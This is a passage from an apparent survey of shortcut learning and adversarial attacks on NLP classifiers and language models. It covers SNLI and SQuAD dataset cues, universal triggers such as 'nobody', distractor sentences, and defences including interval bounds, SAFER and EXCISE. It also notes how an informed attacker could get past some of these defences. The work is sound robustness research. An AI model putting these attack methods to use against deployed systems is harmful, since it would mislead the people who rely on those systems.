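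In SNLI, "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction. Someone who has to contradict a caption about a person doing something can always write that the person is asleep. "Outdoors" and "animal" are associated with entailment, and both ideas appear in the instructions, which give "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for two dogs running through a field. A word can have a high PMI with a label and still appear in few examples. The five words with the highest scores for contradiction each occur in at most 3.2% of contradicting hypotheses, and together they cover at most about 6%.

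PMI also doesn't show whether a correlation is a shortcut. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious, because a single word should never settle the answer. On this view even "wonderful" is a spurious cue for a positive review, since the review might say "not wonderful". That standard seems too strict for judging whether a model has learned something useful. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dog is an animal, so a model that connects "animal" with entailment has learned something partly right.

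### Leaving out part of the input

Researchers can check for all such cues at once with a partial-input test. They remove part of every example, train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples with the same part removed. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, fastText, on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%. Hypothesis length was one clue, because workers often wrote an entailment by dropping words from the caption and a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail.

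A classifier succeeded on SNLI without seeing the premise, which shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the label. It doesn't show that models given both sentences use those cues, because this classifier had only the hypothesis to use. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it hadn't. ESIM, a strong model at the time, labelled 92.6% of the easy examples correctly but only 71.3% of the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues.

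The gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. The hard examples are the ones the classifier got wrong, so a model that copied its answers would score zero on them. Out of every 100 test examples, ESIM correctly answered about 24 that the classifier got wrong, and missed about 5 that the classifier got right. ESIM must therefore have used something else as well, probably the premise. The hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, such as unclear wording.

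In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran partial-input tests on reading comprehension. They replaced the questions or the passages with random ones, or with gibberish containing the possible answers, and trained existing models on the result. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets. The models differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

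| Dataset | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who-did-What (missing names in news) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (missing names, anonymised) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Children's books, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's books, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The model predicted missing prepositions slightly better without the story than with it. A sentence like "she sat ___ the chair" can be completed without the story, so the model isn't really cheating, but the test can't measure whether a model understands the story. Similarly, Balepur and colleagues found that a language model that answers from the options alone may have inferred the missing question.

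SQuAD looks the best designed of the five datasets, as Kaushik and Lipton say, but AddSent misled sixteen models on it, apparently because the models matched words in the question with words in the passage. A model needs both texts to do this, so testing models on the question alone or the passage alone could not have revealed it.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination gave away the label:

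| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so its PMI with each label is zero and a model given only one sentence learns nothing from it. But a model given both sentences can get every answer right using the code words, without understanding either sentence.

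SNLI contains a milder case. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When it also saw the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6% and correctly classified 15% of the previously hard examples. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", and the right label was contradiction. The most similar training examples included captions about children smiling at a camera. A low partial-input score therefore rules out only the cues that the test could detect.

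### Deleting words until the answer changes

Input reduction tests an already trained model instead of training a new one. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word least important to the model's prediction, and stopped when any further deletion would have changed that prediction. They defined a word's importance by the effect of deleting it, much as TextFooler does. They estimated this effect with the gradient, but report that testing every deletion picks the same words, so an attacker who sees only the model's probabilities could also use input reduction.

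One SQuAD question asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage said that the Panthers had practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, the question no longer specified a team, but the model still answered Stanford, about as confidently as before. It did the same when only "did practice Super" was left. Removing words in this way shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.3 words and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5.

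People did much worse with the shortened texts. Their F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on SNLI's entailment examples fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. Their accuracy on contradictions fell only from 76.2% to 60.6%, so the remaining words may still have held some information.

The model's confidence on "did practice Super" may have little to do with how it handles a complete question, so it doesn't establish that the model answered the original question from those two or three words. Feng and colleagues offer another explanation, that neural networks are overconfident on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Nobody had trained this model to be unsure about such fragments. The removal of "Broncos" is better evidence than any later removal, because the question was still nearly complete.

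With only three labels, chance could also explain many of the one-word hypotheses. If a model labeled single words at random, the chance that at least one word from a seven-word hypothesis would keep the original label is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or 94%. The search is more restricted than this because the label has to survive every deletion, but it does look for the shortest text that keeps the label. Chance is a weaker explanation when a model picks exactly the same answer from a SQuAD paragraph.

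### One trigger for every input

Most attacks target the model's handling of a single text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a word or phrase that causes the same error on as many texts as possible. Their search starts with a filler such as "the", uses the gradient averaged over many examples to estimate which replacement would do most to cause the error, and repeats. The search needs white-box access, but once the trigger is found, anyone can add it to a text without querying the model.

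On SNLI, adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.5% to 0.15%. This word and others were found by a search, and they also lowered the accuracy of a version of the model with different embeddings, which the search hadn't used.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the triggers with the word statistics of the training data. All ten words in their list of triggers for contradiction ranked in the top 3% by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that label, and "nobody" ranked first. For neutral, eight of ten were in the top 2%. They also chose words by PMI alone, without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut accuracy on entailment examples to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8%, respectively. An attacker with the training data could therefore find an effective trigger by counting words.

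This is good evidence that the models could use SNLI's cues. The errors fall in the classes that SNLI's statistics predict, which unfamiliar input can't easily explain. Adding "nobody" moved 99% of the entailment examples to contradiction, while adding "championship" moved 98% to neutral. But some of the added words change the right answer. "Naked people are outside" makes a claim that "people are outside" doesn't, and readers might take "nobody" as a clumsy negation. "Tv" is a fairer test, since it adds little except its association with contradiction.

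The attack rarely pushed a prediction toward entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the cue for entailment is the number of words the two sentences share. One fixed word can't increase this overlap for every pair, so this kind of attack would fail to reveal the cue even if the model used it constantly.

Word statistics explain much less on SQuAD. There, the attacker adds a trigger to the start of the paragraph, a short string containing the answer the model is meant to give, such as "january 2014" for questions beginning with "when". The table shows how often BiDAF, the reading-comprehension model that Jia and Liang also attacked, gave exactly that answer.

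| Question type | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words around it | With words found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The high-PMI words are those that often occur near the answers to each type of question, and the figures are for the best of 20 combinations. These words help with "who" questions but otherwise add little. Some trigger words make sense, such as "because" for "why" questions. But "how" appears in a trigger for "who" questions, even though it never occurs near the answer to a "who" question in the training data. A successful trigger therefore doesn't have to reflect a simple cue in the dataset.

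Wallace and colleagues also cut each question down to its question word. The triggers then worked on every "who", "when" and "where" question. They take this as a sign that the model picks whatever fits the question word, but a bare "when?" has no right answer, so choosing a date isn't a mistake. The full questions are more informative because the triggers worked on fewer than half of them, so the rest of the question often helped prevent the attack from working.

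### Planting a shortcut in the training data

With a real dataset, researchers have to guess which cues a model might have learned. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) controls the cues by making two versions of each SQuAD question it uses. One question asks when Luther graduated. In the first version, the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so the model only has to find the date.

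They then trained models on datasets with different proportions of shortcut questions. BiDAF's F1 on the challenging versions was 69 when none of the training questions had a shortcut and 55 when 90% did. BERT's scores fell too, and both models' scores also fell with a second shortcut, in which the passage repeated the question's wording.

BERT also needed less training to learn shortcuts, reaching an F1 of 90 on the shortcut questions after 250 steps and on the challenging ones after 350. When Lai and colleagues blocked part of its last layer, it needed 96 working units to reach 91 on the shortcut questions and 384 on the challenging ones. This suggests why models learn shortcuts early. Each training step changes the model in the direction that reduces total error fastest, and finding the only date in a passage is an easy way to improve on many questions at once. If 90% of the questions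 have a shortcut, little error then remains to push the model toward anything harder. When only 10% did, the gap between the two kinds of question widened at first, then narrowed slightly as the model got better at the challenging ones.

BiDAF's score may also have fallen from 69 to 55 because it trained on fewer paraphrases, whether or not the shortcuts interfered with learning. The training set always had 6,306 questions, so a mixture with 90% shortcut questions contained only about 630 challenging ones. Training BiDAF on those 630 questions alone would separate the two effects. Even when trained mostly on shortcut questions, the model still scored 55 on questions designed so that shortcuts would fail.

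### Can ignore the premise, or does ignore it?

The main objection is that people who discover a cue are too quick to assume that models depend on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person with exercises that happen to give the answer away. The student has to cheat if the teacher removes half of each exercise, but may still learn to do it properly when given the whole thing.

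They tested this with RoBERTa, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They selected examples that a simple model could solve, either from the hypothesis alone or by counting words, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise put the girl in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara, so the correct label changed from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still predict contradiction.

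RoBERTa's average accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI examples was about 73%. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, got only 16%, so simple word cues couldn't have solved them. Srikanth and Rudinger seem right to conclude that RoBERTa uses the premise. Their claim that accuracy was consistently above 70% is wrong, because it was only 42% when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment. In many of those cases, the model apparently kept predicting a label that the hypothesis suggested, even though the new premise no longer supported it.

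A model can therefore use the premise and still give too much weight to the hypothesis. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the extent of this automatically. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from a random other pair. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the label should change to neutral. They replaced the premise rather than deleting it because a model may behave oddly when half of its input is missing.

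The models changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases on MultiNLI, but in at least 97% on RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind with weaker cues. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions without an answer, they did so in about 98%. Elazar and colleagues present the SQuAD result as a case where cues exist but models don't rely on them. However, they acknowledge that a model could score well by looking for words shared by the question and the passage. It would find few in a random passage and predict that there was no answer, so a high score doesn't rule out the kind of word matching that AddSent exploits.

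The low scores on MultiNLI aren't conclusive either. Workers wrote its neutral hypotheses with a particular premise in mind, so a model trained on it may be unfamiliar with pairs of completely unrelated sentences. The test also doesn't work on SNLI, whose captions mention "a man" or "a person" so often that neutral was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs Elazar and colleagues checked. They left SNLI out.

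### Combining the tests

To show that a model used a cue on ordinary inputs, a researcher has to start from ordinary inputs. Adding "nobody" to a sentence shows what the word can do, but not whether the model needed it in a sentence that already contained it. For that, the researcher has to change the cue without changing the meaning, and then change the meaning without changing the cue. An invented set of examples for "sleeping" might look like this:

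| Premise | Hypothesis | Right label | Answer from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is riding a bicycle. | The man is sleeping. | contradiction | contradiction |
| A man is riding a bicycle. | The man is taking a nap. | contradiction | no reason to prefer contradiction |
| A man is dozing on a bench. | The man is sleeping. | entailment | contradiction |
| A man is dozing on a bench. | The man is taking a nap. | entailment | no reason to prefer contradiction |

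The second and third rows can separate a good reader from a model that has only learned that "sleeping" means contradiction, which the first row alone can't do. People should label all the versions to catch edits that make an item ambiguous. The hypotheses should be a random sample of those that contain the word, not ones that an attack has already found to be fragile.

A control edit is also necessary, because any change to the text might lower accuracy a little. Suppose a model correctly labels 190 of 200 contradictions that contain "sleeping". Replacing "sleeping" with "taking a nap" lowers this to 150, and replacing some other word with a synonym lowers it to 184. The model then relies on "sleeping" for about 34 of the 200 answers, or 17%.

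If nothing changes, the cue may still be a shortcut, because the hypothesis may contain a second cue that the model falls back on. A further check is to train a second copy of the model on data in which "sleeping" is equally common under all three labels. If that copy no longer reacts to the word, the original model probably learned the reaction from its dataset.

The strongest claim that a model relies on a shortcut needs four results for the same model. Its training data contains a measured cue, its answers change when only the cue changes in ordinary text, its answers fail to follow a change in meaning when the cue stays the same, and both effects disappear after balanced training. The evidence for SNLI comes close. ESIM and Decomposable Attention did worse on examples without the usual cues, and the statistics predicted which words fooled them. But the test with edited premises used a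 different model, RoBERTa, and none of these experiments replaced a cue word in an ordinary hypothesis with another expression for the same thing.

### Cues in large language models

It is often hard to trace a large language model's shortcut to its training data, because outsiders can't check what the data contained. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that models associate grammatical patterns with subject areas and do worse when a familiar pattern appears in a different area. It treats its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2, the instruction dataset that contains the correlation. A drop in accuracy can still show that such a model reacts to a pattern, but not where it learned to do so. The study doesn't cover reasoning models.

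The prompt, like training, can affect how a model responds to an attack. Elazar and colleagues gave GPT-3 pairs from MultiNLI with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-3 changed its answer after 93% of the premise swaps. With one example for each label, this fell to 66%, although extra examples generally made it more accurate on ordinary pairs. They suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset. If so, the examples must at least have prompted it to use the memorised labels, since it would have memorised them with or without examples.

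Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown data by planting the correlations themselves. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Lai et al., 2025) plants them at different strengths and concludes that they undermine common methods for detecting a language model's false statements, including methods based on the model's confidence. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has avoided a shortcut.

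Recent work also focuses more on editing one cue at a time. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so counting the pattern doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A second model then edits texts to test whether a classifier responds to the pattern. The method can't test patterns that the first model doesn't propose.

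*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models that read the record of an AI agent's work and judge where the agent went wrong. It moves one cue within a record while leaving the actual error in place, so a change in the judge's answer comes from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a judge that normally uses the cue to find the error might guess at random once the cue moves. Counting only how often the judge follows the cue to its new position would miss this dependence.

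## Can training or input cleaning remove the weakness?

Retraining on attacked text helped in most of the cases above, but mainly against the attack that supplied the training examples. For example, a reading-comprehension model retrained on AddSent's distractors did almost as badly as before when the distractors appeared in a different position with different fake answers. A defender can instead clean the input before it reaches the model, prove that certain changes can't alter the label, or collect harder training data.

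How well a defence appears to work depends on how hard someone tried to break it. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of texts that a model labels correctly in every version the attacker is allowed to make. A real attack tries only some of those versions, so accuracy under attack can be higher than robust accuracy but never lower. The gap may be large if the attacker didn't know about the defence.

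### Recognising words before classifying them

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser is a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between in no particular order, so "heart" and "herat" are the same input. "Trial" and "trail" are also the same input, and the network can only tell them apart from context.

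The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can leave any other word as typed, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with "a", which reveals little about sentiment. The table shows BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews. The attacker tried every allowed edit to the inner letters of the longer words.

| Treatment of unrecognised words | Recogniser's error rate | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
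|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recogniser | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Left as typed | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The option with the most recognition errors gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to its lower sensitivity, the share of an attacker's misspellings that reach the classifier as distinct inputs. Sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser left unknown words as typed and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". Fewer distinct inputs give the attacker fewer chances to find one that works. This may also explain why one edit lowered the accuracy of the undefended BERT by 44.5 points but that of a word-level network by only 20.6, since the word-level network receives most misspellings as the same unknown token.

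Replacing words with "a" also erases correctly spelled names. This lowered BERT's accuracy at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases from 89.0% to 84.0% on unaltered text.

The attack appears to have taken account of the defence by searching against the recogniser and classifier together, but it could make only two edits. When Jones and colleagues allowed one edit in every word, accuracy with the recogniser fell to 53.2% on film reviews and averaged 35.3% across six tasks.

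### Giving confusable words the same code

A recogniser can't always recover the original word. "Aut", for instance, could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". Jones and colleagues avoid this choice by giving confusable words the same code. Their simplest method links every pair of words that share a possible misspelling and gives a single code to all words connected by a chain of links. No permitted typo can then change a vocabulary word's code.

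This merges more words than necessary. "At" and "about" get the same code because other words link them, although they have no misspelling in common. A second method therefore chooses groups that maximise

Φ = γ × Fid + (1 − γ) × Stab, where Stab = −Σ ρ(w) × |B(w)|.

Here ρ(w) is how often the word w occurs, and |B(w)| is the number of codes that its misspellings can reach. Fid is high when common words have separate codes, and γ sets the balance between the two aims. Separating "at" from "about" leaves the misspellings of "abet" spread over more than one code, but this matters little because "abet" is rare. BERT then receives the most common word in each group instead of the original word. The table gives averages over six tasks.

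| Defence for BERT | No attack | Heuristic attack | All permitted typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Training with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Codes, simplest groups | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Codes, balanced groups | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings, but they produce very few different codes. For 66% of the film-review sentences, every permitted version had the same code, so Jones and colleagues could test all the possibilities. The 71.3% figure therefore holds even against an attacker who knows the codes, if the attacker makes at most one edit per word and keeps each word's first and last letters.

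The codes lower accuracy on ordinary text by 10.1 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the codes are worth using only when attackers alter more than about 14% of the inputs, since 10.1/(10.1 + 71.3 − 6.6) = 0.135. A spam filter might receive that many altered inputs, but a service that sorts customers' reviews probably wouldn't.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training texts, of

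max L(x′, y; θ), taken over all permitted versions x′ of the text x,

where L is the model's loss and y the correct label. Finding the maximum exactly is usually impossible, so an attack takes its place. Pruthi and colleagues attacked their model, added some of the misspelled texts that fooled it to the training data with their correct labels, and trained it further. They then attacked the updated model and repeated the process until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes such training on adversarial texts from white-box methods, which build the effect of a damaging change into the training loss.

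The process raised BERT's accuracy only from 45.8% to 47.0% against one edit, and lowered it from 24.6% to 20.2% against two. Training error was low, but the model didn't generalize to misspellings of new words. This is plausible for a subword model, because learning the tokens in "herat" helps little with those in "moxing".

Searching for new attacks during training is also slow. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) decided against it because every training step would need its own search. They needed more than three hours to run the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on 1,000 film reviews, so attacking 20,000 training reviews once would take over 60 hours. A faster attack finds weaker examples, and Jia and colleagues cite a character-level model that was trained against a fast attack but still failed against a more thorough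 one.

Adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data raised a word-level CNN's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%. Random copies can't cover many of the versions an attacker could choose. Even with only five substitutes per word, a 20-word text has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions, and testing a million of them per second would take 116 years. The median review in these experiments had 10³¹ versions.

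### Bounding every substitution at once

Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of listing every version of the text. Suppose a small network represents each word by one number. Across all permitted substitutes, the first word's number a lies between 1 and 2, and the second word's number b lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the network calculates h = 2a + b, then h lies between 1.5 and 4.5. If any positive h means a positive review, no combination of substitutes can change the label. A real network needs a range for every number in every layer, but the calculation still takes only one pass.

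The ranges can be much wider than necessary. If the next layer computes h − 2a, the true result is b, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the method treats h and a as unrelated and gives a range from −2.5 to 2.5, five times as wide. To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues trained the model to minimise a weighted average of its ordinary loss and the upper bound on its loss. The table shows the CNN's results on IMDB.

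| Training | No attack | Genetic attack | Proven correct for all substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | not reported | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last model's robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower it by at most 0.8 percentage points. For the model trained with random substitutions, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%. Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long as ordinary training, but checking 1,000 reviews took only five seconds.

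The guarantee applies to each review separately. If a review passes the check, the model labels it correctly no matter how many of its words an attacker replaces, provided each replacement comes from a fixed list for that word. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence. Jia and colleagues based the lists on the genetic attack's substitutes. The guarantee doesn't cover synonyms missing from the lists, misspellings, or added or deleted words.

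The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the listed words mean the same thing. People rated the genetic attack poor at preserving meaning. If a list allowed "just" as a replacement for "hardly", a model that met the guarantee would have to keep its label even when the swap changed the meaning, so it would be overstable by design.

Poor synonym lists would harm shared codes even more. Jones and colleagues say that their method extends easily to synonyms. But Jia and colleagues calculated that if words linked by chains of neighbours shared a representation, one group would contain 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

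*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) showed that interval bounds also work for character substitutions. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the bounds don't work for BERT because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers.

### Voting over random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains a guarantee for BERT against synonym substitution without looking inside the model. It makes 5,000 copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from up to 100 related words, and takes a majority vote of BERT's predictions on the copies. Synonyms have mostly the same related words, so swapping one for another hardly changes the copies and can't change the vote much.

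For each word x, let qₓ be the smallest share of its set that also belongs to the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may replace every word, the vote share of any label can change by at most

q = 1 − (product of qₓ over all the words).

The label is safe if the winner's lead over the runner-up is greater than 2q, since the winner could lose q and the runner-up gain q. If a text has ten words and qₓ is 0.99 for each, then q = 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, and the lead must exceed 0.19. The defence adds 0.046 to the required lead to allow for chance in the 5,000 copies, so with two labels the winner needs about 62% of the vote. For 50 such words, it needs about 92%. Real reviews are longer still, but many of their words don't raise q. Words without synonyms have a qₓ of 1, and so do words in synonym groups of fewer than 100, because the whole group shares one set.

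On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT. TextFooler had cut an undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With a CNN, they certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for interval bounds. The size of the related-word sets strongly affected the results. With sets of 20 words, the CNN was 88.47% accurate on ordinary text, but they could certify only 65.58% of reviews because small sets overlap less. Sets of 1,000 words changed the texts so much that ordinary accuracy fell to 67.54%.

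This guarantee has the same limits as the last one, and it is also probabilistic, with the test wrongly certifying an unsafe text at most 1% of the time. The test runs the classifier 5,000 times per text but needs only the labels, so in principle someone could use it with a language model they can only query, though doing so would be very expensive.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports a larger drop in accuracy for SAFER, from 96% to 82% on ordinary text, in exchange for some robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, the best result in its comparison but well below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had reported. The two papers probably used different synonym lists or test conditions, so their certified accuracies aren't directly comparable.

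### Questions written to beat a model

A defender can also try to remove the shortcuts from the training data. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages that a model would get wrong. The worker highlighted the correct answer, and the model then gave its own. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40%, the model won and the worker tried again. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, for about $27,000 in total.

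Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa, the strongest model, on 44.0%. The longest run of words shared with the passage averaged two words for the questions that beat RoBERTa and three for SQuAD's, so a model trained on the new questions would gain less from word matching. The new questions were also harder for people. For 17% of them, none of the three people who tried gave the expected answer, and the researchers removed these questions from the test data.

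Bartolo and colleagues found that models trained on questions written to fool a model also did well on ordinary questions from SQuAD, though less well when the workers had to beat a stronger model. But the SQuAD questions came from different workers at a different time. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that difference by randomly assigning workers to write questions either against a model or without one. Both groups saw the same passages and received the same base pay, and those writing against a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

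The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on 11,300 questions of each kind. The last column uses Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches.

| Training questions | Test: fooled BERT | Test: written without a model | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 71.2 | 84.8 | 55.1 |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 69.8 | 87.8 | 64.9 |
| Written without a model | 65.3 | 88.9 | 62.8 |

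Training on the questions that had fooled BERT raised F1 by 5.9 points on questions of that kind but lowered it by 7.7 on Natural Questions. Models trained on adversarial questions also usually did worse on 12 other datasets. Some of the harm seems to come from keeping only the questions that fooled the model, since RoBERTa did better on Natural Questions when its training data included the failed attempts. When Kaushik and colleagues added each set of new questions to 23,100 of the original training questions, F1 on Natural Questions was about 80 in all three cases, so the new questions neither helped nor hurt there.

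The workers could study the model they were trying to beat, so they had more information than most automatic attacks use. But the test questions were written to fool earlier models, so these results don't measure how easily the same workers could have fooled the retrained ones.

### Restricting a language model's answers

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and most of its users can't do it at all. Some recent defences therefore leave the model's parameters unchanged. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, restrict which tokens can count as an answer. At each step t, the model gives every token i a probability pᵢ. The method subtracts a penalty γ from every token that isn't on a list of permitted answers, divides by a constant τ, and adds up the results:

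Sᵢ = Σₜ (pᵢ − γ × [i is not permitted]) / τ.

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The token with the highest total wins, and dividing every score by τ doesn't change which token that is. A penalty of 1 amounts to a complete ban, because no probability exceeds 1.

Yao and colleagues tested small Llama and Gemma models on multiple-choice questions with irregular spacing, such as an extra space after "Answer:". On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the spacing lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.08% to 34.31%. Restricting the tokens and listing the permitted answers in the prompt raised it to 56.09%. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy fell from 42.99% to zero and recovered to just over 40%.

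Gemma also scored zero on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so it was almost certainly producing something other than an answer letter. The method corrects that fault, but it permits every answer letter, so it can't help when an attack, such as a magnet option, makes the model prefer the wrong one. The researchers used spacing errors set in advance, so they didn't test the method against an attacker, informed or not.

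### Blocking the distracting sentence

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) try to find a distractor and stop the model from using it. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of medical exam questions. In one case, the patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". When the model reasoned in writing, it called the parrot a red herring but still chose "teardrop cells".

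One possible remedy is to switch off the attention heads that earlier studies had linked to distraction. This raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the right one. The models were avoiding whatever the sentence suggested rather than ignoring it, which helps only when attackers suggest wrong answers. Blocking all attention to the added sentence gave about 65% accuracy in both cases.

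EXCISE has to find that sentence, so it blocks each sentence in turn and measures how far the lead of the model's current answer falls. In an invented example, the answer "teardrop cells" leads by 2.0. Blocking a sentence about the patient's spleen reduces the lead to 1.6, while blocking the sentence about the parrot turns it into a deficit of 1.5, so the parrot sentence has more influence on the answer.

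The most influential sentence may describe a vital symptom, so EXCISE makes a second check. It compares the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case, and blocks the sentence only if the two are unusually different. Without this check, accuracy on unaltered questions fell by 8 to 10 points. The table compares EXCISE with two simpler methods.

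| Model | Questions | No defence | Told to ignore irrelevant text | Model rewrites the case first | EXCISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unaltered | 63.4% | 64.0% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | With distractor | 33.7% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unaltered | 61.7% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With distractor | 40.7% | 40.5% | 55.7% | 57.4% |

Telling the model to ignore irrelevant text had almost no effect. Rewriting the case helped Llama much more than Qwen, and it worked only when the rewrite left out the distractor. EXCISE needs about 25 passes through the model per question, so it is 18 to 20 times slower than answering directly, though still faster than rewriting. It also needs access to the model's attention and internal representations, so a company could use it on its own model but its customers couldn't.

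Hong and colleagues selected the distractors by how badly they misled a different model, not by whether they got past EXCISE. An attacker who knew about the defence could write a sentence that fits the case better. Remarks about a relative's medical history already fit more closely, and the second check let through 14% to 19% of them in questions where they had changed the answer. The attacker could also add two sentences that suggest the same wrong option, and at least one would remain because EXCISE blocks only one sentence per question. In one test, the researchers added up to three more irrelevant remarks, but none of these favoured a wrong option.
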